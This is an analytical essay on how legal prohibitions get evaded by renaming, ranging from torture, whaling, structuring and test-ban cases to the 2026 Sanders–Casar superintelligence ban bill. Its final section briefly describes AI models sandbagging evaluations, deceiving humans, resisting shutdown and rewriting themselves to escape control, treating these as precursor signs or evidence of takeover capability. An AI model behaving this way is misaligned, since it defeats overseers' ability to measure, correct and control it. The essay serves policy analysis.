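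The cables come from the 251,287 American diplomatic messages that WikiLeaks published in 2010 and 2011. European officials press American officials about detainees in them, often in private. Concern about where prisoners would be sent helped delay a Dutch deployment to Afghanistan by nearly two and a half years. China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba accused the United States of hypocrisy, a charge that assumes the norm is valid. Schmidt and Sikkink found no government that applauded torture or declared the norm dead.

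Some governments borrowed the American vocabulary. A European Union official said in 2004 that Sudan had taken over the American concept of "illegal combatants" to justify some of its actions. After a coup attempt in the Comoros, the authorities subjected detainees to what they called "enhanced interrogation techniques". When an American official complained about abuses in the Gambia in 2006, the speaker of its parliament compared his country's policies to those at Guantanamo Bay.

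To measure the practice itself, Schmidt and Sikkink used a dataset that scores each country's use of torture from 0 to 2 each year. Across 202 countries, the average rose mostly between 1981 and 1990 and stayed roughly flat after 2000. They also looked separately at the forty states that had helped the CIA by assisting in kidnappings, hosting secret prisons or torturing prisoners on its behalf. These states did not differ significantly from the rest before 2001, but their scores got worse relative to the others afterwards. Democracies among the forty showed no such worsening.

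Schmidt and Sikkink think that working with the CIA gave some governments a "green light". They considered whether closer scrutiny had merely uncovered more abuse, but found this unlikely because European investigators exposed European governments, while the jump in scores in 2006 and 2007 came almost entirely from countries outside Europe, such as Algeria, Yemen and Jordan. A harder objection is that the CIA wanted help from countries where it expected to find al-Qaeda suspects, and those governments had their own reasons to torture more after 2001. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the American legal argument from the effect of working with the CIA, since a Jordanian interrogator could learn what Washington would tolerate from that work without reading Bybee's memo.

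In their view, the expectation of punishment protected the norm best. Irish officials worried that a rendition flight through Shannon airport could put their government in breach of the torture conventions. An Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for a kidnapping in Milan, and the European Court of Human Rights ordered Poland to pay $250,000 to two men whom the CIA had held there.

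### How violations sharpened the definition

Lesch argues that a norm may come out of such disputes with a clearer text because a court or committee has to establish the facts and decide whether they amount to a breach, and in doing so it spells out what the norm means. In the 1960s and 1970s, the European human rights bodies ruled against Greece and then the United Kingdom, and the European Commission of Human Rights worked out a definition of torture that the drafters of the 1984 UN convention adopted.

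The UN Committee against Torture later found that interrogation methods used by Israel and the United States violated the convention. In 2008, after its disputes with both countries, it issued a "general comment" that restated that the ban is absolute and clarified where it applies. Lesch concludes that these institutions did more to develop the norm than the powerful states that contested it.

However, a general comment is guidance and doesn't bind states. Such rulings can also make a norm less clear, as the European ones did by leaving an ambiguous threshold that Bybee could exploit. A ruling that a harsh practice falls just short of the forbidden category may give the next government an argument for using it.

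### The realist reply

Realists, who explain international politics by power and interest, doubt that any of this matters much. They think a state chooses its policy first and its words afterwards, and that a label restrains nobody when the stakes are high. Birdsall cites *The Limits of International Law*, by Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, as an example of this approach. As a government official, Goldsmith withdrew Bybee's main memo in 2004.

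The cases give realists a good deal of support. The CIA waterboarded prisoners despite the taboo on torture, one of the strongest in international politics. If Ukraine's evidence is right, Russia has used tear gas in trenches thousands of times despite a treaty that plainly forbids it.

But the theory explains the secret memos less well, because a government that chooses words merely to placate the public has no reason to write a long legal opinion that it hopes the public will never read. CIA officers wanted the opinions because they feared prosecution. Former leaders of the agency wrote in 2014 that it had stopped the programme twice to make sure that the Justice Department still considered it lawful. Each time the lawyers let it resume, so the law delayed the interrogators but did not stop them. The officers' fear of prosecution is also better evidence of the force of an enforceable statute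 than of the force of a taboo.

Stimmer, in *The Politics of International Norms*, compares the ban on torture with another rule that the United States tried to reinterpret, the right of self-defence. In 1986 the United States bombed Libya after an attack on a Berlin nightclub. France and Spain closed their airspace to the bombers, and 79 states condemned the raid in the UN General Assembly. After September 2001 the United States again claimed a right to attack a state that sheltered terrorists. NATO, Russia and China went along, and only a handful of states openly objected. In the same years, at the height of its power and facing the same enemy, the United States failed to win acceptance for a narrower definition of torture, so power alone can't explain why one reinterpretation was accepted and the other rejected.

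A realist could answer that interests still explain the difference. Many governments wanted more freedom to strike at terrorists abroad, and few had anything to gain from endorsing waterboarding. That is a reasonable reply, but a realist who makes it concedes that a powerful state needs others to accept its label and may fail to win their acceptance, and so can no longer claim that labels have no effect.

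The Second World War is a better test of whether a taboo restrains anyone when the stakes are high. The European powers had large stocks of gas and did not use it on the battlefield, even when some of them faced destruction. Realists attribute this restraint to fear of retaliation. Price doubted that this fear was enough to explain it, because it did not stop the same governments from bombing one another's cities.

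### Signs of erosion

A taboo is more likely to be eroding if other people accept the new label, if nobody later tightens the boundary, if the practice spreads, and if those who do it stop hiding it.

| Sign | Torture | Riot control agents | White phosphorus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do others accept the new label? | Courts and UN bodies refused; a few governments borrowed it | Yes for policing, no for battle | Yes in law, where a smoke shell is not an incendiary weapon; many critics refuse |
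| Did anyone tighten the boundary? | Yes, with UN guidance in 2008 and an American list of permitted techniques in 2015 | Yes, with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids their use as a method of warfare | No, the definition of 1980 still stands |
| Did the practice spread? | Not worldwide, but it grew among states that helped the CIA | Ukraine reports more than 14,000 Russian attacks since 2022 | Armies have used it repeatedly, but no reliable count shows a trend |
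| Does the actor hide it? | The United States did until 2006, then defended it openly | The United States defended its use in Vietnam; Russia denies using it in Ukraine | The United States and Israel first denied using it, then called it lawful |

The evidence on torture is mixed. The redefinition failed abroad and in the courts, but it influenced the CIA's partners and American opinion. The rule on riot control agents became much stricter after Vietnam, and Russia's denials suggest that it still has authority. Russia appears to be breaking the rule on a large scale without redefining it. Unpunished violations like this can also weaken a norm, but in a different way from the one McKeown described.

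White phosphorus never had a taboo of the same kind. Armies have long treated it as an ordinary smoke munition, and the dispute is mostly about whether it should be condemned as chemical and incendiary weapons are. The failure to tighten the definition therefore shows that critics have not yet created a taboo, not that an old one has decayed.

Secrecy is the least reliable of the four signs. A government may hide an interrogation method out of shame, or because prisoners could prepare for it. Openness is easier to interpret, since an official who defends a practice by name evidently thinks that enough of the audience will tolerate it.

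Secrecy can also delay the other signs. Stimmer finds that the United States largely hid its practices and legal opinions until 2004, and that allies meanwhile accepted its assurances because they trusted it as a liberal democracy. The open rejection that Birdsall and Lesch describe followed leaked memos, photographs from Abu Ghraib prison and reports of secret prisons. Before then, foreign courts and committees could not reject the American definition of torture because it was secret, but officers were already using it to decide what they could do to prisoners.

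## Which ways of writing a prohibition resist renaming?

Bybee could approve the waterboard partly because Congress had banned "severe" pain without defining "severe". Armies can use white phosphorus to burn people because Protocol III classifies a shell by its design. Better drafting might have closed either gap, but evaders can usually look for another, and a ban broad enough to close every gap will catch people nobody meant to punish. The legal scholar Buell (2011) describes this dilemma in *Good Faith and Law Evasion*. Each new narrow rule takes resources to make, and lawmakers who keep issuing them may still lag behind evaders. Broad standards give enforcers too much discretion and expose people to penalties they don't deserve. Buell also thinks it is a mistake to tolerate evasion if much of the harmful activity takes place near the edge of a rule.

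### Checking a claimed purpose against the conduct

In 2010 Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice over its scientific whaling, which Buzas used as his example of evasion. The whaling convention lets a government authorise its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and exempts that killing from the convention's other limits. Japan dropped its objection to the moratorium on commercial whaling in 1986, and the following season its ships began killing Antarctic minke whales under research permits. In 2005 it started a larger programme, JARPA II, with yearly targets of 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales.

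In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice asked whether the design and implementation of Japan's whaling programme were reasonable in relation to its stated research objectives. The judges did not have to define science or discover what Japanese officials really wanted. They rejected Australia's four-part definition of scientific research and offered none of their own. They accepted that officials might have other motives, since governments often pursue several goals at once, but held that the research objectives alone had to justify the programme. The general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention works similarly, by comparing the "types and quantities" of chemicals with a permitted purpose.

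Japan's catches did not match its research plan:

- Its ships killed 853 minke whales in the first season, about 450 in each of the next several, 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13.
- They killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks at all.
- After about 3,600 minke deaths, Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers, neither of them related to the programme's objectives.

Japan killed fewer whales than planned and said it could still get meaningful results from the smaller catch. That made its target of 850 hard to explain, yet it never revised its targets or objectives. The judges also found no sign that it had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. They accepted that some of the data required dead whales and that the work was broadly scientific, but ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not "for purposes of" research and ordered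 Japan to revoke them.

Two of the three rules that Japan had broken mention only "commercial" whaling, so a government might argue that a programme that doesn't qualify as research isn't commercial either. The Court ruled this out by holding that the rules cover all whaling except genuine research and aboriginal subsistence hunting. Australia therefore didn't have to prove that Japan was hunting for profit, and Japan could not have escaped the rules by inventing a fourth kind of whaling.

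As Payne (2014) noted in *Australia v. Japan*, the ruling did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or rule out future whaling that met the convention's requirements. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In October 2015 it excluded disputes about living marine resources from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and that winter its fleet returned with a new research plan for 333 minke whales a year. It killed exactly 333 in each of the next four seasons, so critics could no longer cite a gap between plan and catch. Japan left the convention at the end of June 2019, gave up Antarctic whaling, and began openly commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

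The new target was less than half the old one but more than three times the last catch the Court had considered. The judgment made the scientific label harder to use, but it also showed Japan fairly clearly what kind of programme might pass. Japan eventually abandoned the label, though by then it had also left the treaty.

### Banning whatever resembles a listed drug

Drug laws traditionally list banned compounds by name, so a chemist who slightly alters a listed molecule may produce a legal drug with much the same effect. The American Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. Under the usual reading, a prosecutor must prove that a compound's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on one of the two strictest lists. The prosecutor must also prove that it has a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or that the seller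 claimed or intended such an effect. The law then treats the compound as a drug on the strictest list if the seller meant people to consume it.

Sellers tried to use that proviso by calling their powders "bath salts" and printing "not for human consumption" on the packets. The label didn't necessarily protect them, because a jury could look at the price, the customers and what the seller told buyers. In 2018 Congress added that such a label is not enough by itself to show that the seller didn't intend people to take the drug.

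The words "substantially similar" have caused more trouble, because chemists have no agreed measure of similarity. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found the Act too vague to apply to the compound alphaethyltryptamine, after experts disagreed about whether it resembled a banned drug. Most courts have rejected the vagueness objection. But one jury's verdict doesn't bind the next, so two juries may reach opposite conclusions about the same substance. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reduced the unfairness somewhat by requiring proof that the defendant knew either that the law controlled the substance or which substance it was, including the features that make it an analogue.

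Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 forbids anyone to produce or supply any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines, and leaves drugs that were already illegal to the older law. As with the American list of permitted interrogation techniques, everything without an exemption is banned. Because the Act doesn't compare new drugs with old ones, changing a molecule doesn't avoid the ban if the new one still has a psychoactive effect.

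The Act was more effective against renaming than against the drugs themselves. It quickly removed "legal highs" from the high street, and a 2018 Home Office review found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling them. But street dealers took over some of the trade, and use remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners.

Its exemptions also gave defendants a new defence. In 2017 two trials over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed after evidence that the gas was a medicine and therefore exempt. The Court of Appeal ruled later that year that canisters sold for getting high were not medicines. Even so, in 2023 the government put nitrous oxide on the ordinary list of controlled drugs, which also made it illegal to possess the gas for recreational use.

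### Forbidding people to split a sum of cash

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. FinCEN's *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet from the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, gives the example of Jane, a woodcarver who needs $18,000 in cash for supplies. If she withdrew it in two halves on the same day, the bank would have to report the combined total. Instead, she cashes a $9,000 cheque on Monday and another on Tuesday, so neither day's total exceeds $10,000.

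Jane has still committed a federal crime, called structuring, because she split the sum to avoid the report. It doesn't matter that the money is hers or that wood is legal. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum of five years in prison. The maximum rises to ten years if the offender is breaking another law at the same time or if the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

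The same-day rule adds up only one day's transactions, so anyone can evade it by waiting until the next day. The structuring offence covers that case. The regulators' definition, in FFIEC's *Appendix G*, includes transactions "in any amount", at any number of banks and on any number of days, if the customer's purpose is to evade the report. A law that limited the computing power used in a single AI training run would likewise need a rule for adding up separate runs.

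The offence depends on purpose, so two customers can make the same deposits and only one of them be guilty. FFIEC, a council of American bank regulators, warns that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday may not be structuring. A shop may just take in about that much. The bank has to look at the account's history and what else it knows about the customer.

Congress created the offence of structuring because splitting payments to avoid a report used to work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, several federal appeals courts had not treated it as a crime before 1986. Defendants then argued that they hadn't known about the new law. One of them was Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who took $100,000 in cash to a Reno casino to pay down a debt. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank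 buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the word "willfully" in the statute meant prosecutors had to prove he knew that structuring was illegal. Prosecutors had to drop many cases. Eight months later Congress removed the word for this offence, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the report.

Making structuring a crime has not ended it. It is still one of the suspected crimes that banks report most often, according to FFIEC, although each report also means that a bank noticed it. The government can also change the reporting threshold. In September 2026 it renewed an order requiring money services businesses in certain areas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026).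 It also encouraged them to report customers who seemed to be keeping their transactions under $1,000 to avoid the requirement.

### "Any other nuclear explosion"

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The term was plausible, since the United States and the Soviet Union both had programmes that used nuclear explosions for engineering. But the same device could be used to dig a canal or destroy a city. Canada had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium on condition that India use it peacefully, and after the test it ended its nuclear cooperation with India. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said the device had been a bomb.

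India had broken no test-ban treaty. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which India had joined, prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Its negotiators added the second phrase because a state might otherwise test weapons under the pretence of peaceful work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, an analysis of the later Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Calling an explosion peaceful therefore did not exempt it, but the treaty did not cover underground explosions, and India's was underground.

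Keeping a separate category for peaceful nuclear explosions took the superpowers a lot of work. In 1974 they agreed to ban underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, and two years later they needed a companion treaty for peaceful explosions, as the National Academies recount.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 reuses the phrase "any other nuclear explosion" and omits the list of places, so the ban applies everywhere. China wanted to keep underground peaceful explosions, but accepted the wording in return for a clause that lets a review conference reconsider them, though only by consensus and with an amendment that would preclude any military benefit. A government can't get around the ban by claiming that an explosion was meant to dig a canal, because the ban applies whatever the purpose.

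Governments then argued over the word "explosion". The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, reports that the United States and Britain wanted to continue very low-yield "hydronuclear" tests. China feared that it lacked the technology for these and proposed banning any weapon test that releases nuclear energy. Indonesia wanted to ban all nuclear weapon testing, with or without an explosion. Governments tended to prefer wording that would restrict their rivals more than themselves. The institute also reports that the Pentagon was still pressing for tests of up to 500 tons in 1995, until France backed a complete ban on 10 August and President Clinton followed the next day.

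The finished treaty doesn't define "explosion". American negotiators thought a technical definition unnecessary and probably troublesome. The US government maintains that computer simulations, laser fusion and "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, are not explosions and remain lawful. A state would therefore struggle to escape a ban on a physical event by renaming a large one, but it could still dispute whether a very small one happened.

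Sensors can settle many of these disputes. The treaty's monitoring network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, although the first was probably smaller than a kiloton. Much smaller blasts are harder to detect. Since 2019, the United States has accused Russia of experiments with a slight nuclear yield, which Russia denies. Inspectors can visit a suspected site under the treaty only once it is in force, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) still lists it as "not in force".

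### Looking past the form in tax law

Taxes give people a strong financial reason to rename things. The Duke of Westminster, for example, arranged to pay his gardener through an annuity under a deed, while the gardener went on doing his usual work. The Duke could deduct an annuity from his taxable income, but not wages. In May 1935 the House of Lords allowed the deduction, reasoning that the tax authorities had to accept the legal form of a genuine transaction.

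The American Supreme Court had taken another approach that January, in *Gregory v. Helvering*. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares in another firm. If the company had handed her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a new company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it six days after creating it and took the shares. Every step followed the statute on corporate reorganisations, which would have spared her the dividend tax. The Court agreed that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by lawful means, but called her scheme "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization".

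American judges developed this reasoning into a doctrine of economic substance, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the tax saved, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The first requirement resembles the whaling judges' comparison of a programme with its stated aim, and the second resembles the purpose element in structuring.

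Before 2010, the doctrine's results were hard to predict, because judges who agreed that substance mattered could still disagree about how much of it a trade had. In 1992 the computer maker Compaq bought ten million Royal Dutch securities and sold them back within about an hour, a trade that made sense mainly because it produced a foreign tax credit. The Tax Court disallowed the credit, but an appeals court allowed it in 2001.

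Britain has tried to make the outcome depend less on one official's opinion. Under its general anti-abuse rule of 2013, an arrangement is abusive only if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority must also consult an independent panel before it applies the rule. The reasonableness test protects ordinary tax planning, but it also means the rule does not cover schemes that a reasonable person might just about defend.

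### What broad drafting costs

People can obey a rule only if they can tell what it forbids. Even chemists with laboratories disagreed over alphaethyltryptamine, so a shopkeeper without one may be unable to tell whether a powder is legal to stock. Congress's response to the Ratzlaf ruling created a different problem, because a customer who splits a deposit to avoid the nuisance of a report may go to prison without ever having heard that splitting is a crime.

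The structuring law also offers unusually good evidence of what enforcers may do with a broad offence. The tax service's inspector general (TIGTA) audited its seizures of money suspected of being structured. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) reports that the auditors could determine the money's source in 278 investigations, and that it was legal in 91 percent of them. The owners included restaurants, jewellers and petrol stations. In 54 cases they gave reasonable explanations for keeping their transactions under $10,000, and agents mostly seem not to have looked into them.

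These agents were supposed to be disrupting criminal enterprises. TIGTA attributes the pattern partly to the Justice Department, which had encouraged "quick hits". In a quick hit, officials seized money and negotiated a settlement instead of building a slower case against drug traffickers. If a drafter widens an offence to catch clever criminals, enforcers may use it on the people who are easiest to catch.

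The IRS changed its policy in 2014 and later invited some 1,800 owners to ask for their money back. In 2019 Congress limited seizures for structuring to money from an illegal source or money structured to hide another crime, as Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* describes. The limit protects shopkeepers, but structuring is still a crime.

The lawful activity that a prohibition deters is harder to measure, because nobody records the deposit a nervous shopkeeper doesn't make or the experiment a chemist abandons. The government's drug advisers warned in 2015 that the bill behind the Psychoactive Substances Act could cover harmless or even helpful substances, since nobody could list every desirable exemption. Parliament did lengthen the list of exemptions to include approved scientific research.

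### Identifying the evader

Buell proposes that the law identify evasive people by their state of mind instead of trying to describe every evasive act. He argues that some legal doctrines of good faith already work this way. The structuring offence works in much the same way. Depositing $9,900 is an offence only if the customer chose the amount to avoid a report, so a shop that happens to take in that much has not broken the law.

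This is a good answer to overbreadth if someone carries out the inquiry. In the seizures that TIGTA audited, agents generally relied on the pattern of deposits and didn't first ask the owners for information. The statute required a purpose of evasion, but in practice a run of small deposits was often enough for owners to lose their money.

A well-advised actor can also prepare for an inquiry into good faith, as the CIA did before it used waterboarding. Buell writes about criminal and corporate law, where investigators can often compel documents and testimony, and the method is harder to apply to governments. A whaling programme passes through many ministries and budgets, and its officials may have different aims. Under the International Court's objective test, judges don't have to decide whose aims count as Japan's. That test seems better for large organisations, while a test of state of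 mind is more useful against an individual.

### What each technique needs

All of these techniques depend on something that people can measure, a body that can give a decision and access to the facts.

| Technique | What people can measure | Who decides | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking purpose against conduct | Planned catches, actual catches and published research | The International Court, until Japan withdrew such disputes | Mostly Japan's own plans, permits and catch figures |
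| Banning similar drugs or effects | Chemical structure and effect on the nervous system | Courts, with help from experts who may disagree | Seized samples, labels and sales records |
| Forbidding splitting | Cash moved by one customer over time | Courts, though agents seized money first | Records that banks must keep |
| Banning the physical event | Shock waves and radioactive traces | No treaty body can order an inspection yet | Sensors outside the tester's control, except for very small blasts |
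| Looking past the form | Change in economic position apart from tax | Tax authorities and courts | Tax returns and audits |

Access to the facts is the hardest of these to secure when the suspect holds them. Banks record Jane's withdrawals without her cooperation, and seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion. But a taxpayer can hide a scheme in a long return, so American law doubles the penalty, from 20 to 40 percent of the unpaid tax, for taxpayers who do not adequately disclose a transaction that lacks economic substance. The case against Japan rested largely on figures Japan had reported. If Japan had kept its targets and catches secret, the judges would have had very little to compare.

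## What exactly would a ban on superintelligence prohibit?

The judges in the whaling case could compare Japan's catches with its research plan because whales can be counted. Superintelligence has no agreed unit of measurement, so lawmakers who want to ban it have to choose what the law will restrict. They could prohibit systems based on an outcome, such as the power to overthrow governments, or a capability, such as outperforming people at most tasks. They could instead limit an input, usually the computing power used in training, or forbid an activity, such as letting AI systems build their own successors.

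The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an American bill of September 2026, draws on all four.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September and introduced on 23 September would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

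People who broke the law could go to prison for up to twenty years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their description of what the ban would cover between the two dates. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave the first description. The second appeared in a release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

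| Part of the definition | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance | An AI that "exceeds" human performance |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Hidden abilities | Covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach that level | No mention |
| Danger | Can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Can "destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government |

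Stan's account of the bill matches the later version on the main point, that a system would have to outperform humans in most domains or tasks.

### Did the first wording ban AGI?

Many authors use "AGI" to mean roughly a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, so the first wording can be criticized for banning AGI under the name of superintelligence. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day the summary came out, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the summary's definition of superintelligence covered a new commercial product.

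The sponsors may not have intended this. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described systems that "surpass human intelligence". Someone could still defend the broader version on the grounds that AGI might build superintelligence so quickly that a ban has to start earlier. But that is an argument for banning AGI, and its supporters should make it openly. People who want to ban superintelligence haven't necessarily agreed to ban AGI, and using one word for both is a step towards dilution.

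The later wording does not cover a system that equals people without surpassing them, or one that surpasses people in many fields but not in most. An example of the second kind is a system that is superb at mathematics, programming and hacking but poor at everything else. The bill might still cover that system as a danger to humanity, or pause it as advanced AI.

The phrase "can easily be modified" covers a very capable model whose developer has held its abilities back, for example by teaching it to refuse certain requests or by denying it tools. Without the phrase, the developer could argue that the product on sale doesn't exhibit the forbidden capabilities, even if an engineer could restore them in an afternoon.

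Even the later wording covers much more than superintelligence in the usual sense. Bostrom's definition and the preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* require a large margin in nearly every domain. Under the bill, a system slightly better than people in 51 of 100 domains would exceed them in "most".

### Better than which people, and at what?

To prove that a system exceeds human capabilities, a prosecutor would need test results, which exist only once the developer has trained the model far enough to test it. By then the developer may already have built what the law forbids. The developer also normally runs the first tests, and it may run the only tests on a model it deploys internally.

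A company that wanted to stay outside the ban could dispute the meaning of "human" performance, which could be that of an average adult, a trained professional or the best person alive. Neither of the sponsors' descriptions specifies which. The company could also dispute the list of domains. If mathematics is one domain, an AI mathematician scores one point, but if algebra, geometry and statistics are separate domains, it scores three. The company would presumably favour a list with many domains in which its AI performs poorly, such as comforting children or repairing boilers.

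It is also hard to tell whether a machine matches human ability or exceeds it. Suppose a program gives legal advice exactly as good as a competent lawyer's, but gives it in seconds and to a thousand clients at once. Its owner can say that it only matches the lawyer, while the lawyer may feel that it exceeds what a lawyer can do.

Chemists also had trouble deciding which drugs were "substantially similar", and a judge in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to one of them. A court might find "most domains" too vague as well, particularly when a defendant faces twenty years in prison. Test results can also mislead, because a model may score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. This can happen because the developer trained the model to do it or because the model has developed a goal that a low score serves.

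An American bill of 2025 tried to define artificial superintelligence more specifically, though it would evaluate advanced systems and not ban them outright (ETO AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The definition covers AI that can work for long stretches on its own, think at least as well as people in most fields, and perhaps rewrite itself to escape human control, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. These conditions exclude a program that is clever but passive. They would also help someone evade the definition by removing one feature and keeping the rest.

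### Defining superintelligence by the harm it could do

The bill's other test for superintelligence is whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity. A British bill, one of those covered in Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), uses a similar test. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. It concerns AI that could seriously damage national security through its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

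With this kind of definition, the wording of the rule matches its purpose almost exactly. A company can't avoid the ban by calling its system an assistant if the system could overthrow a government. The definition also does not cover most AI. Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, argues in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* that governments can prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors without affecting many harmless specialised applications.

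Only an actual takeover would prove conclusively that a system was capable of one, and by then no court could enforce the law. Before that, prosecutors would need indirect evidence, such as a model's success in breaking into simulated networks or resisting a shutdown command. The developer could reply that success in a simulation doesn't show the model could take over a real country, that the company's safeguards would stop it, or that no single model could do it without help. So little is known about the subject that a jury could easily find reasonable doubt. Bybee's organ-failure test for torture set its threshold too high in the same way.

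Both bills try to address this by acting on earlier warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes the last of these as a warning sign to watch for, which is much weaker than a ban. If the provision is a ban, the item on deception needs narrowing, because any chatbot that writes fluent English can write a convincing lie.

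### Counting operations

Stan reports that the pause on advanced AI would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that, so the pause would cover models of a size that the industry passed years ago.

Evidence about computing power is available early, because a developer has to obtain chips and electricity before it can train a large model. Suppliers and cloud companies keep their own records of what they sold, whether or not the developer wants them to. An inspector could therefore prevent a violation, or find it while training was still under way.

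A developer can respond by stopping at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, or by disputing which operations count, especially if it has spread the work over several training runs. It can also find a more efficient method. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need only 10^24 in a little over two years, and would escape the pause. Better tools or more time to work on each answer can also improve a model after training, without adding to its training total.

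The 2025 bill set its threshold for advanced AI at 10^26 operations but allowed the energy secretary to propose another definition, subject to approval by Congress, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. Requiring a vote each time protects companies from arbitrary changes, but it delays updates to a threshold that needs to change quickly.

Lawmakers can also regulate the machines. An earlier congressional bill, published on govinfo, defined a "covered data center" as machines in one place with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations, presumably per second, which is about the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40 percent of its maximum, such a centre would reach 10^25 operations in about three days. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would restrict the data centres. A building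 of that size is hard to hide or rename, but it can also serve hospitals and weather forecasters, so a rule about buildings restricts a lot of work unrelated to superintelligence.

### AI that builds AI

Casar told reporters that the bill also targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. People who worry about superintelligence often expect it to arrive this way, as each generation of AI designs a better one faster than humans can follow. Banning recursive self-improvement would let regulators step in before anyone knew how capable the resulting AI would be.

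The evidence would be records of who wrote the code, who chose the experiments and how much computing power the AI systems controlled. These records would exist while the work was going on, but they would be on the company's own computers. A large training run at least leaves traces in the electricity company's records, but an AI system that redesigns a training method may leave none outside the building. Regulators would therefore need inspectors on site or an employee willing to talk.

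A company's simplest defence would be to keep a person involved. If the law covers only AI that works "without human input", an engineer who approves each of the AI's proposals arguably supplies that input, even if she approves three hundred a day and understands ten of them. The company could also say that its AI is a programming tool. Programmers have used software to write software for decades, and nobody thinks a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, should need a licence.

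The sponsors have also described this part of the bill in two ways, as a ban on a capacity and as a ban on a process. In the release of 23 September, Casar spoke of halting "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". A ban on the capacity could cover any model that programs well enough, even if nobody used it to develop AI, whereas a ban on the process would let a company own such a model as long as it wasn't used for AI research.

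Evidence tends to come earlier when the definition describes a step on the way to superintelligence, and later when it describes the danger itself.

| Definition | Earliest useful evidence | What would prove a violation | How a developer could stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Before training | Records of chips, electricity and operations | Train more efficiently or stop just below the limit |
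| Activity | During research | Code histories and logs of experiments | Have an employee approve the AI's work |
| Capability | Late in training or after it | Test scores compared with people's | Dispute the tests, the domains or the people |
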